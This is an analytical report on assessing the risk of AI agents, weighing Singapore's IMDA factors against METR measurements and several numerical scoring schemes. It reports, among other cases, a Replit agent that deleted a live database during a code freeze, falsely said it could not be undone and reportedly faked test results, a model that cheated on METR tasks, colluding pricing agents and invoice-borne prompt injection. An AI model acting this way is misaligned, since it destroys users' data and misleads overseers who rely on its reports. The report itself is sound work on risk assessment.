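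The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described rollback as covering database changes. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an incident monitor, describes the loss as permanent, but its text is AI-generated and Fortune's account of the recovery contradicts it.

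Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced automatic separation of development and live databases, improvements to rollback, and a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code.

Scope explains more of the damage than any of Singapore's other four factors. The agent could write to the live database, even during the freeze. Separate databases would have limited the damage however badly the agent behaved.

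An assessor applying the domain factor could have underrated the risk, because Lemkin was running an experiment, and a mistake in an experiment usually does little harm. Khoo and colleagues, who cite this incident, give the same failure a moderate impact rating in a hypothetical coding tool, because that tool deploys apps only to a test environment. But Masad wrote that Replit's agent had been working in development when it deleted production data. A moderate rating is justified only if the agent cannot affect anything outside the test environment.

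The other access factors explain little of the damage. IMDA's contrast for sensitive data is about leaks, whereas the reports describe data loss, which can be expensive even when all the information in a database is public. The damage also did not depend on access to another company's systems, apart from the Replit platform itself.

An undo function helps only if someone knows about it and tries it. The deletion was reversible all along, but that was no use to Lemkin while he believed the agent's claim that it wasn't. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. A firm should therefore not rely on an agent to assess the damage it has done. According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page, the agent also reportedly fabricated test results and data, which can delay the discovery that anything needs undoing.

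### How often agents take irreversible actions

One incident doesn't show how common such actions are. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives figures from real use. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers who build on its Claude models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as editing a file or sending a message. Privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the data, so Claude classified each call from its context. Claude scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10 and judged whether the action was reversible, whether the agent had safeguards and whether a person was involved. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

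Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Most actions were low-risk. The groups with higher average risk scores included planting backdoors to steal access keys (6.0), moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory (4.8), retrieving patients' records (4.4) and deploying fixes to live web applications (3.6). Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest actions were security tests rather than real operations.

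The 0.8% is a share of calls, not tasks. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of 50-call tasks would include at least one irreversible call (1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33). Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of task, so the true share is likely to be lower. Anthropic could not measure it because it had no reliable way to link its customers' calls into whole tasks.

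The sample is also skewed towards reversible work. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, with repeated edits to the same file counted separately, and developers can usually undo an edit to code. The share of irreversible actions could rise as agents move into sales, finance and customer service, where more actions reach outsiders. But irreversible actions are not necessarily harmful, and most emails to customers presumably do no damage.

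The figures on human involvement are upper bounds, since Claude sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Measured involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users let the agent run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to active monitoring. Monitoring can work well for code, but interrupting an agent can't undo an email it has already sent.

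### Overlaps and omissions

Singapore's factors overlap. Suppose the invoice agent pays $40,000 to a fraudster. The agent works in a field that tolerates little error, it can reach the bank's systems, it can write as well as read, and the money may be impossible to recover. Four of the five factors apply, but all four reflect the agent's ability to send money. This overlap is harmless in a checklist, where it gives the assessor four chances to notice the danger, but it becomes a problem when a firm rates each factor and adds up the ratings.

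None of the five factors covers how many people a failure affects. Suppose a billing agent overcharges 40,000 customers by $2 each. No single bill looks serious, and the firm can refund any customer who complains, but the total is $80,000 and most customers may never notice. AURA-Eval's scale mechanism would miss this too, because it counts what one action affects directly, and each of these actions affects one customer. IMDA does warn elsewhere in its framework about the speed of agents and about errors that grow from step to step, as when a false inventory figure leads to excessive orders. A firm can include repeated errors in its impact assessment by estimating the harm from a typical small error and multiplying it by the number of times the agent could repeat the error before anyone intervened.

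The list also has no factor for who bears the harm. IMDA describes pricing agents at different companies that observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude. Such an agent might need no sensitive data, and its owner could reverse a price change at any time, so it could look fairly safe on those factors, even though customers would pay more and the owner would profit. IMDA names unfair treatment among the harmful outcomes of agents but has no impact factor for it. The other two lists partly cover this. Khoo and colleagues single out hiring and performance assessment as sensitive uses, and Shang and colleagues treat harm to a child as worse than the same harm to an adult who is comfortable with technology.

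Another omission is how long a failure is likely to go unnoticed. A company can correct a false ledger entry by changing one line if a clerk finds it the same afternoon, but it may have to revise its accounts and its tax return if an auditor finds it a year later. AURA-Eval's oversight mechanism covers only checks before an action takes effect, and assessors usually judge reversibility as if repairs would start at once. For each kind of action, an assessor could write down who would notice an error, and how soon, if the agent reported that everything had gone well.

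## What makes an agent's failures more likely

IMDA lists five factors that affect how likely an agent is to fail: its autonomy, the complexity of its task, its exposure to external systems, whether an outside party supplies or operates it, and the complexity of the whole system. The last two date from May 2026. IMDA illustrates each factor by comparing a safer agent with a riskier one but gives no failure rates, so assessors need another source to estimate the size of each effect.

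### Autonomy

IMDA expects an agent that uses its own judgment at every step to be less predictable than one that follows a written procedure, and so to make more errors.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy more narrowly, as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by the role that the user plays. The invoice agent could work at any of them:

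| Level | User's role | What the user does | The invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | A clerk processes each invoice and asks the agent to find the purchase order |
| **2** | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The clerk handles disputed invoices while the agent handles routine ones |
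| **3** | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks, but may be unable to take over | The agent runs the whole batch and asks the clerk how to treat partial deliveries |
| **4** | Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action | The agent asks the clerk only about invoices over $5,000 |
| **5** | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off, but cannot steer it | The agent pays every invoice by itself |

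IMDA cites this scale but describes only four degrees of human involvement, none of which matches the consultant role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for classifying agents that firms build in-house, adopts all five levels and calls for more rigorous governance at the higher ones.

Stricter governance of more autonomous agents makes sense if autonomy makes harm more likely, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect. An agent that processes invoices misreads them just as often without a clerk checking its work, but nobody corrects the misreadings. Feng and colleagues argue that simple errors can then compound over many steps. They also argue that some material is so complex that a user who intervenes adds errors the agent would have avoided. The paper does not measure either effect.

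OpenAI's data on its own researchers gives a rough idea of how much agents still depend on people. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that in September 2026, jobs that would take a person four to eight hours needed human intervention more than half the time. At level 5, nobody could have intervened in those jobs. The figure isn't an error rate, though, because some of the interventions may only have supplied missing information.

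A firm could also mislead itself by comparing the agents it already has. It will probably give the most freedom to agents that have worked well or that do simple jobs, so its most autonomous agents may have the fewest errors. Feng and colleagues propose a fairer test called assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the tester allows approvals, then consultation, and so on until the agent passes.

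The company could try this on 500 old invoices for which it already knows the correct handling. If the agent gets 96% right alone and 99% right with a clerk's approvals, the three-point difference is the effect of autonomy for that agent and that clerk. The real difference could be smaller because the clerk may be more alert during a test than during normal work.

### Task complexity

According to IMDA, a task's complexity depends on how many steps it has and how much analysis each step requires. Extracting action points from a meeting transcript, for example, is simpler than applying a nuanced data-sharing policy to requests from outsiders.

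An agent is more likely to make an error on a task with more steps. Suppose it gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors on different steps are independent. Its chance of getting all *n* steps right is then *pⁿ*. An agent that is 99% reliable per step therefore has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of completing 50 steps without an error, and about a 13% chance of completing 200. To have a 95% chance of completing 50 steps without an error, it would need to be about 99.9% reliable per step.

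This formula gives the chance of an error-free run, but an agent can make mistakes and still get a good result, because it can notice and correct some of them. If the agent in the example corrects 80% of its errors before they matter, its uncorrected error rate falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and its chance of finishing 50 steps with no uncorrected error rises from 61% to about 90%. A coding agent can often detect its errors from failed tests, but the invoice agent may get no such signal after it pays the wrong supplier.

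The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from a non-profit that tests AI models, reports on a GPT-5 agent's attempts at tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had been a coin toss, all six results would have agreed on about 3% of the tasks (2 × 0.5⁶), not two-thirds.

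An agent that pays invoices might read most suppliers' invoices perfectly but misread one supplier's layout every time. Its average error rate would look low, yet that supplier would never receive the right amount. Running the agent again would repeat the error, and a test that left out this supplier would miss it. An assessor therefore learns more from error rates for each kind of task than from one average.

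### Measured task lengths

METR measures reliability over whole tasks, so it doesn't have to assume an error rate per step. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to complete most of them and records how long they take. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human completion time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined in the same way. Both horizons describe the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works on it.

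Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the following values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, and the last column divides the first horizon by the second:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 5 |
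| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 6 |

If errors were independent and the number of steps grew in proportion to human time, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon for every model (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8). All six ratios are higher than this. For Claude Opus 4.6, the formula would turn a 50% horizon of 12 hours into an 80% horizon of almost 4 hours, but the fitted value is 70 minutes. We would expect this pattern if a model fails some fairly short tasks every time. A firm that used the formula to estimate reliability on shorter tasks from the 50% horizon would be too optimistic.

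The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose steadily beyond that. Extending the length of task a model can complete from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

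The figures for the strongest models are also very uncertain. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to more than 60. In Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR's David Rein calls the measurement "extremely noisy". The main difficulty is that there are too few hard tasks. According to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that its measurements above that length are unreliable.

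Cheating can make an agent's failures look like successes. METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the horizon would be about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate. A firm that relies on automatic checks could, like an automatic scorer, record a faked result as a success.

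METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, and according to its full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. This supports the second half of IMDA's factor, since a short task can still be hard if it requires judgment.

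Agents do considerably worse on real work than on METR's original tasks. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the models may have improved less than these figures suggest.

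Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. METR's figures are in hours, partly because it times people who are new to the project and take longer than someone who already knows it. METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

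Newer models still have this problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

None of these figures measures the probability of harm. An agent that gives up and reports that it is stuck may do no damage, while the agent that took someone else's place in a gym class did harm even though it succeeded at its task. An assessor can use METR's results to judge whether a task is well within an agent's abilities, but still has to find out what the agent does when it fails.

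### Exposure to external systems

IMDA considers whether an agent is exposed to external systems and who maintains them. It treats an agent that reads an internal knowledge base maintained by a trusted team as safer than one that reads the open web. The main danger is prompt injection, as in the invoice with hidden text about a supplier's bank details. Prompt injection works because a language model receives both its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart.

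An agent's exposure therefore depends on who can write the text it reads, which is not always the team that maintains the system. Trusted staff may maintain the invoice agent's internal archive well, but if it stores emails from suppliers, it contains text from outsiders. An assessor who only noted that the archive is internal would underestimate the agent's exposure.

Feng and colleagues note that more autonomous agents also offer attackers more points of entry, and that an agent at level 4 autonomy may store its user's passwords and other credentials.

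Test results for prompt injection are hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, or about 10% for 10 attempts and 63% for 100. An attacker who uses email can make many attempts because each message costs almost nothing to send.

Real attempts to attack an agent are not independent. A filter that recognises a trick will stop every copy of it, so 100 identical emails may achieve no more than one. But an attacker who can see how the agent responds can improve each new attempt. For a test result to be useful, testers therefore need to report how many attempts the attackers had, whether they could adapt, which safeguards were switched on, and what any percentage refers to. If testers attack each of ten agents 100 times and succeed once against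 each, they can correctly report either that 1% of attacks worked or that 100% of the agents were successfully attacked.

Even a careful test doesn't measure how often people will try to attack an agent. An agent that can make payments is a more attractive target than one that summarises meetings, so giving an agent more power can make attacks more likely as well as making its failures more harmful. Firms can miss this connection when they use a framework that rates impact and likelihood separately. When the company lets the invoice agent make payments, it should raise its estimates of both likelihood and impact, even though the model and the incoming mail haven't changed.

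### Agents from outside suppliers

Version 1.5 covers whether an outside party provides or operates the agent. IMDA contrasts an agent that the firm develops, maintains and has full visibility into with one from a vendor that reveals little about how the agent operates and processes data. IMDA is concerned with how far the firm can see and control what the agent does.

If the company buys its invoice agent from a vendor, the vendor may replace the model, rewrite the instructions or connect a new tool, and the company may notice only when the agent starts behaving differently. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a new model version can fundamentally change how a group of agents behaves. They advise firms to retest any agent after an update, but a firm can do this only if it knows about the update.

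Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. Any change to the agent's model, tools, instructions or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to apply for renewal, though the process could be quicker for minor updates. Certification would give customers some assurance about products they can't inspect, but it would not show how often the agent makes mistakes.

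IMDA offers no measure of reliance on an outside supplier, and it is less clear than with the other factors whether this raises or lowers the likelihood of failure. A specialist vendor may see failures at hundreds of customers and correct them before a firm with one agent would have encountered them. But relying on a supplier does make the likelihood of failure harder for the customer to estimate. The customer can reduce this uncertainty through the contract, for example by requiring notice of model changes, access to logs and permission to run its own tests.

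### System complexity

The other new factor covers systems in which several agents interact, make decisions together or hand work to each other. IMDA contrasts these with a single agent that works through a sequence of steps. It warns that multi-agent systems can behave in ways that nobody could predict by testing each agent separately.

Reid and colleagues, of Australia's Gradient Institute, explain how this happens. They consider agents that belong to one organisation, which controls how all of them are set up, and describe six ways in which such a group can fail even when each agent seems sound:

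| Failure mode | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Cascading failure** | Agents accept an earlier agent's error and build on it | A forecasting agent reads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000, and other agents order materials, rearrange the factory and book trucks |
| **Communication failure** | Agents understand the same words differently | An engineering agent calls a fragile substation "stable", and a publicity agent announces that people can use power normally |
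| **Monoculture collapse** | Agents that run on the same model share its blind spots | Five fraud-detection agents all miss the same new scheme |
| **Conformity bias** | Agents agree with each other instead of checking | A panel of agents adopts one member's preference for social media and ignores better sales channels |
| **Deficient theory of mind** | Agents misjudge what others know or will do | One agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises prices by 250% and ends the surge |
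| **Mixed motives** | Agents pursue separate goals at the organisation's expense | Agents for different business units reach a compromise on a deadline that suits none of them |

These modes explain the three kinds of collaborative failure in IMDA's framework. Miscoordination can come from poor communication or from wrong assumptions about what another agent will do. Conflict and collusion arise when agents pursue separate goals. The agents that grant and block refunds are an example of conflict, and the pricing agents that settle on higher prices are an example of collusion. The pricing agents belong to different companies, so they fall outside the setting that Reid and colleagues analyse. IMDA considers failures across company boundaries even harder to test for, because a firm may be unable to examine the other company's system.

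Cascades also show the weakness of the simple formula. In the factory example, only one agent makes an error, and the later agents do their jobs correctly with the figure they receive. A person might have questioned an order ten times the usual size, but Reid and colleagues argue that agents typically accept such input uncritically. Counting each agent's own errors would therefore make three of the four agents look reliable, even though the company committed millions to materials it didn't need.

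Shared blind spots can also defeat the common safeguard of having several agents check the same thing. Suppose each of five fraud-detection agents misses 10% of fraudulent payments. If their errors were independent, all five would miss the same payment in one of every 100,000 fraudulent payments (0.1⁵). If they all run on one model and have exactly the same blind spots, together they will miss one in ten, just as a single agent would. Most real systems presumably fall between these extremes. A company can reduce the overlap by using different models, but Reid and colleagues caution that different models often share training data, design and training methods.

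Reid and colleagues also expect less exposure to these failures when one coordinating agent delegates work to specialists than when agents organise the work among themselves. Conformity is more likely when no agent has the job of criticising the others' work. These expectations are based on reasoning, and the examples are invented, so a firm can't use them to put a failure rate in its risk register. They are more useful as a list of things to test. For example, the factory's owner could plant a false forecast in a simulation and see how far it spreads before an agent or a person questions it.

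Complexity also comes from the software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, which connects the model to its tools and manages its work from step to step. In September 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate released guidance on how the harness influences security, governance and operational risk. METR's procedure shows that performance also depends on the harness. Before each evaluation, METR tries the model on a small set of tasks to choose a suitable harness and correct spurious failures. A published score therefore applies to a model in a particular harness, and a firm that puts the same model into its own software can't assume it will be as reliable.

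IMDA adds that a combination of the other factors, such as a complex task and greater autonomy, can make a system complex. Complexity therefore overlaps with the other factors, much as the impact factors overlap with each other.

### Why likelihood is harder to estimate than impact

The company can work out much of the potential impact from its own records of which accounts the invoice agent can reach and how much the bank lets it pay in a day. If the limit is $20,000, the agent can't send out more than that in a day, whichever model it runs on and even if someone manipulates it. The company has no setting that caps the likelihood of a failure in the same way.

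Failure rates are hard to estimate from published incidents because the total amount of agent use is missing. Calculating a rate from the Replit deletion would require knowing how many agents had similar access and how long they worked without deleting anything important. Anthropic's sample of almost a million tool calls has the opposite limitation, because it counts actions but not the harm that followed.

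A firm that tests an agent itself knows how many tasks the agent attempted, so it can calculate a failure rate, but measuring rare failures takes very large tests. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of invoices still has about a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right (0.99³⁰⁰). After a perfect score on 300 invoices, the true error rate could therefore plausibly be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a company that handles 2,000 invoices a month would have about 20 mistakes. METR faces the same problem and publishes no 99% time horizon, because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

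Attackers may change tactics because a company has improved its checks, whereas accidental errors, such as a misread invoice, don't become harder to detect for that reason. Attackers' success rate last year, even if measured accurately, can therefore be too low an estimate for this year.

The models also change quickly. According to Metavert, METR's 50% horizon doubles about every 129 days on METR's current fit. METR typically takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it never evaluates some models. In October 2026, METR's data file had no horizons for any of the leading models released after the early Claude Mythos Preview in April. A newer model will often make fewer mistakes, but it may fail in new ways, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it cheated. A company that switches models therefore can't assume that the error rate will stay the same or fall.

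The company can at least collect better evidence about its own agent. It could record, for each version of the model and the software around it, how many invoices the agent handled, how many errors people found, and how many invoices somebody checked independently. The last number matters because a lack of reported errors may only mean that nobody looked.

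## How ratings become a score and a risk tier

Singapore's national framework lists ten factors that affect impact and likelihood, but gives no scale for rating them, no weights for combining them and no cut-off between a safe agent and a risky one. A firm that follows it has to set these itself.

Six published methods give numerical scores. Some rate each risk separately, some rate a single action or security flaw, and others rate the agent as a whole.

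An invented example makes them easier to compare. An online shop has an agent that answers complaints. It reads customer records (names, addresses and past orders), emails customers, and issues refunds of up to $200 through an outside payment company. It does this without human approval, but a person handles larger claims, and a supervisor reads the agent's log once a day. The agent keeps each conversation in memory until the case closes. The ratings below are judgments, and another assessor could dispute some of them.

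### Rating one risk at a time

In GovTech's method, Khoo and colleagues rate each risk in an agent's register from 1 to 5 for impact (5 is catastrophic) and for likelihood (5 is very likely). The firm sets a minimum for each score. A risk that reaches both minimums is "relevant", and the team has to adopt controls against it.

The first worked case is the research assistant that searches the web. The firm sets minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Prompt injection through malicious websites scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, because attackers have already done it elsewhere and need no access to the system. Poisoned memory scores 3 and 1, because only the system's owner can update the memory. Of the 38 applicable risks, 10 are relevant, and these call for 17 controls.

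In the second case, a more cautious firm assesses the coding tool that builds and deploys web apps. It sets both minimums at 3, which leaves 25 relevant risks out of 48. The share of relevant risks doubles from about a quarter to about a half, but both the agent and the threshold differ from the first case. Khoo and colleagues print full ratings only for the research assistant, so readers can't separate the two effects.

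Those full ratings don't match the totals either. The appendix has 28 rows, 9 of them relevant, but only three of those 9 are among the ten relevant risks named in the main text. Some of the ten are numbered above 46, the last number in the printed register, so the totals probably come from a longer version. The procedure is still clear, but the figures of 38 and 10 only roughly illustrate how much it shortens a list.

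GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers*, an online guide to the same framework, has a different threshold. Teams multiply impact by likelihood and keep every risk that scores above 9. In the guide's example, a fact-checking system, this reduces 35 risks to 6. The two rules can disagree, as four risks of the refund agent show:

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Minimums of 3 and 3 | Product above 9 |
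|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker extracts the whole customer database | 5 | 2 | Drop | Keep (10) |
| Hidden text in an email triggers false refunds | 3 | 4 | Keep | Keep (12) |
| The agent sends one customer's details to another | 3 | 3 | Keep | Drop (9) |
| The agent misreads an order and refunds too much | 2 | 4 | Drop | Drop (8) |

With separate minimums, the shop would need no specific controls against the loss of its entire database. If it used the research assistant's stricter likelihood minimum of 4, it could ignore even a catastrophe with a likelihood of 3. The product rule is better here but would still drop a catastrophe with a likelihood of 1.

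In GovTech's two examples with full ratings, both rules select the same risks, so the problem doesn't show up there. A simple fix is to keep every risk with an impact of 5, whatever its likelihood. This also makes the result depend less on likelihood, which is usually harder to estimate than impact.

### Letting the highest rating decide

GovTech's method produces a list of risks to manage. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, published in July 2026, produces a tier for the whole agent. The assessor rates twelve scoring dimensions from 1 to 3:

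| Scoring dimension | Earns a 1 | Earns a 3 | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy** | A person is involved in every action | Nobody oversees it in real time | 3 |
| **Decision scope** | One specific task | The whole enterprise | 1 |
| **Temporal coupling** | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 1 |
| **Action authority** | Reads or advises | Executes transactions | 3 |
| **System reach** | One internal system | Other companies' systems | 3 |
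| **Blast radius** | One user | The enterprise or the public | 3 |
| **Persistence** | No memory | Long-term memory | 2 |
| **Reversibility** | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 2 |
| **Control authority** | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents | 1 |
| **Data sensitivity** | Public data | Regulated data | 3 |
| **Aggregation risk** | Combines no data | Combines data across sessions | 1 |
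| **Data egress paths** | Constrained outputs | External outputs | 3 |

The refund agent's ratings add up to 26, an average of 2.17. ARC then assigns the tier by these rules:

- **Low:** every rating is 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- **Medium:** the highest rating is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- **High:** any rating is 3, or the agent is at level 5 of the autonomy scale by Feng and colleagues, where the user only observes.

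The refund agent is high risk because it has at least one 3. In fact it has six.

Under these rules the average never affects the tier, although the paper says it separates low from medium. If every rating is 1, the average is exactly 1, so the agent automatically passes the second test for low risk. If the highest rating is 2, the agent is medium even when the other eleven ratings are 1 and the average is only 1.08. In the only other case, where at least one rating is 3, the agent is high even with an average of 1.17. The paper also says that autonomy levels 3 and 4 move a "borderline" agent from low to medium, but it doesn't define borderline.

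The highest rating therefore has a large effect on the tier. Of the 531,441 possible sets of twelve ratings, one is low risk, 4,095 are medium risk and more than 99% are high risk. Real agents don't have random ratings, but none of the seven typical agents the paper scores is low risk. A knowledge assistant that answers questions from internal documents is medium risk because it remembers the current session and reads internal data. A decision support system has an average rating of only 1.42 but is high risk because it may handle regulated data.

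The paper anticipates the objection that this is too restrictive and could discourage useful products. It argues that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property, and that developers who learn of a problem early can build in safeguards. This is a good argument against averaging, but the tier doesn't help a firm decide which of its high-risk agents to examine first, since an agent with six 3s gets the same tier as an agent with one. The shop couldn't lower its agent's tier by removing the refund tool, because the agent would still read personal data and email the public.

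The paper doesn't always apply its own scale strictly. It defines transaction agents by their ability to execute financial or commercial actions, which should give them a 3 for action authority, but it gives its typical transaction agent a 1 and places it in the medium risk tier.

### Multiplying impact by autonomy

*Recursive Governance* combines three quantities in a method for financial firms. Impact (*I*) runs from 1 to 10. Autonomy (*A*) runs from 1, where a person approves every action, through 3, where a person reviews the logs daily, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The tool score (*T*) adds up the agent's tools: 0.5 for each tool that only reads internal data, 1 for reading external data, 2.5 for changes that someone can reverse and 5 for irreversible ones. *T* cannot exceed 20. The risk score is:

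*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

The maximum is 38. An agent is in the top tier at 28.5 or more, in the middle tier from 15.2, and otherwise in the lowest. (The paper calls the most serious tier "Tier 1", which is the name of the least serious tier in ARC.)

The refund agent's impact could be 5, since its payments are direct but small. Its autonomy is 3. Its tools score 10.5, with 0.5 for reading records and 5 each for emails and refunds. Its total score is 0.6 × (5 × 3) + 0.4 × 10.5 = 13.2, which is in the lowest tier. With an impact of 7, the agent would score 16.8 and be in the middle tier.

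The cap on the tool score exists for agents such as the paper's document indexer, which has 60 read-only tools. Adding its uncapped tool score to impact times autonomy would give 32 and rank it above three middle-tier agents, while the capped formula gives 9.2. The paper proves that the tool term cannot reach the middle tier by itself, which is weaker than its claim that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier. In the paper's own inventory, a collateral valuation agent gets 12.6 points from impact and autonomy, which would leave it in the lowest tier, but another 3.2 points from tools bring it to 15.8 and into the middle tier. Sixteen read-only connections would be enough to supply those 3.2 points.

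A more serious weakness is how much human approval lowers the score. An agent with the maximum impact of 10 scores at most 14 if a person approves every action (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20). This puts it in the lowest tier, even if its approvers click through hundreds of requests a day without reading them.

### Multiplying four ratings

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) has the shortest formula:

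risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the business depends on the system, permission is what the system can read and change, and impact is the greatest plausible harm from one failure. The text specifies a five-point scale, but the accompanying table has only three points. The maximum score is therefore 625 on the text's scale or 81 on the table's.

The document's example of high risk is an agent that can change access policies on live systems. It rates this agent 3, 2, 3 and 3 and gives a score of 48, but those ratings multiply to 54. No four ratings from 1 to 3 multiply to 48.

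The refund agent could get a 2 on everything. Staff could take over if it stopped working, a fixed limit constrains its actions, it can make only a narrow range of changes, and the shop could survive a failure. Its score would be 16, but the document has no numerical cut-offs to match that score to a tier. The document's descriptions of the tiers are more helpful. They class a customer support chatbot that issues refunds under preset rules as medium risk because the company can correct its mistakes.

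The Alliance points out that a multiplied score falls sharply when one rating improves. Lowering a rating from 3 to 2 cuts the total by a third, and lowering it from 2 to 1 halves it. This gives a firm a reason to narrow an agent's permissions, but when an assessor is unsure between two ratings, the choice changes the total by just as much.

### Averaging across dimensions

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score individual actions, so an agent could go ahead with one refund and ask for help with the next. For each scoring dimension, such as privacy or reversibility, a language model or a person rates the action from 0 to 1 in every relevant context. These ratings are averaged with weights within a dimension, and the results are then combined in the "gamma score":

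*γ* = *u*₁*r*₁ + *u*₂*r*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*r*ₙ

Here *r* is a dimension's average rating and *u* is its weight, which Satta Chiris and Mishra leave to the user. To put the score on a scale from 0 to 100, the user divides *γ* by the sum of the weights and multiplies by 100. Under the sample thresholds, scores below 30 are low, scores from 30 to 60 are medium, and scores above 60 are high.

Suppose the refund agent is about to pay a customer $180. An assessor gives equal weight to four dimensions and rates lack of oversight 0.7, difficulty of reversal 0.6, unfairness 0.3 and risk to privacy 0.2. The score is 45, which is medium.

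If the assessor then adds four dimensions that hardly apply to a refund and rates each of them 0.1, the score falls to 27.5, even though the refund is as risky as before. That score is low under the sample thresholds, so the agent may go ahead automatically. This matters in practice because AURA lets a language model generate dimensions while the agent is running.

AURA partly addresses this by also calculating the variance of the ratings and recommending a targeted review when the score is low but the variance is high. An optional measure of concentration, 200 times the standard deviation, runs from 0 to 100. In this example it rises only from 41 to 46 after the four dimensions are added, and the paper doesn't specify what counts as high. A fixed list of dimensions for each kind of action would be a more reliable safeguard.

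### Scoring a security flaw

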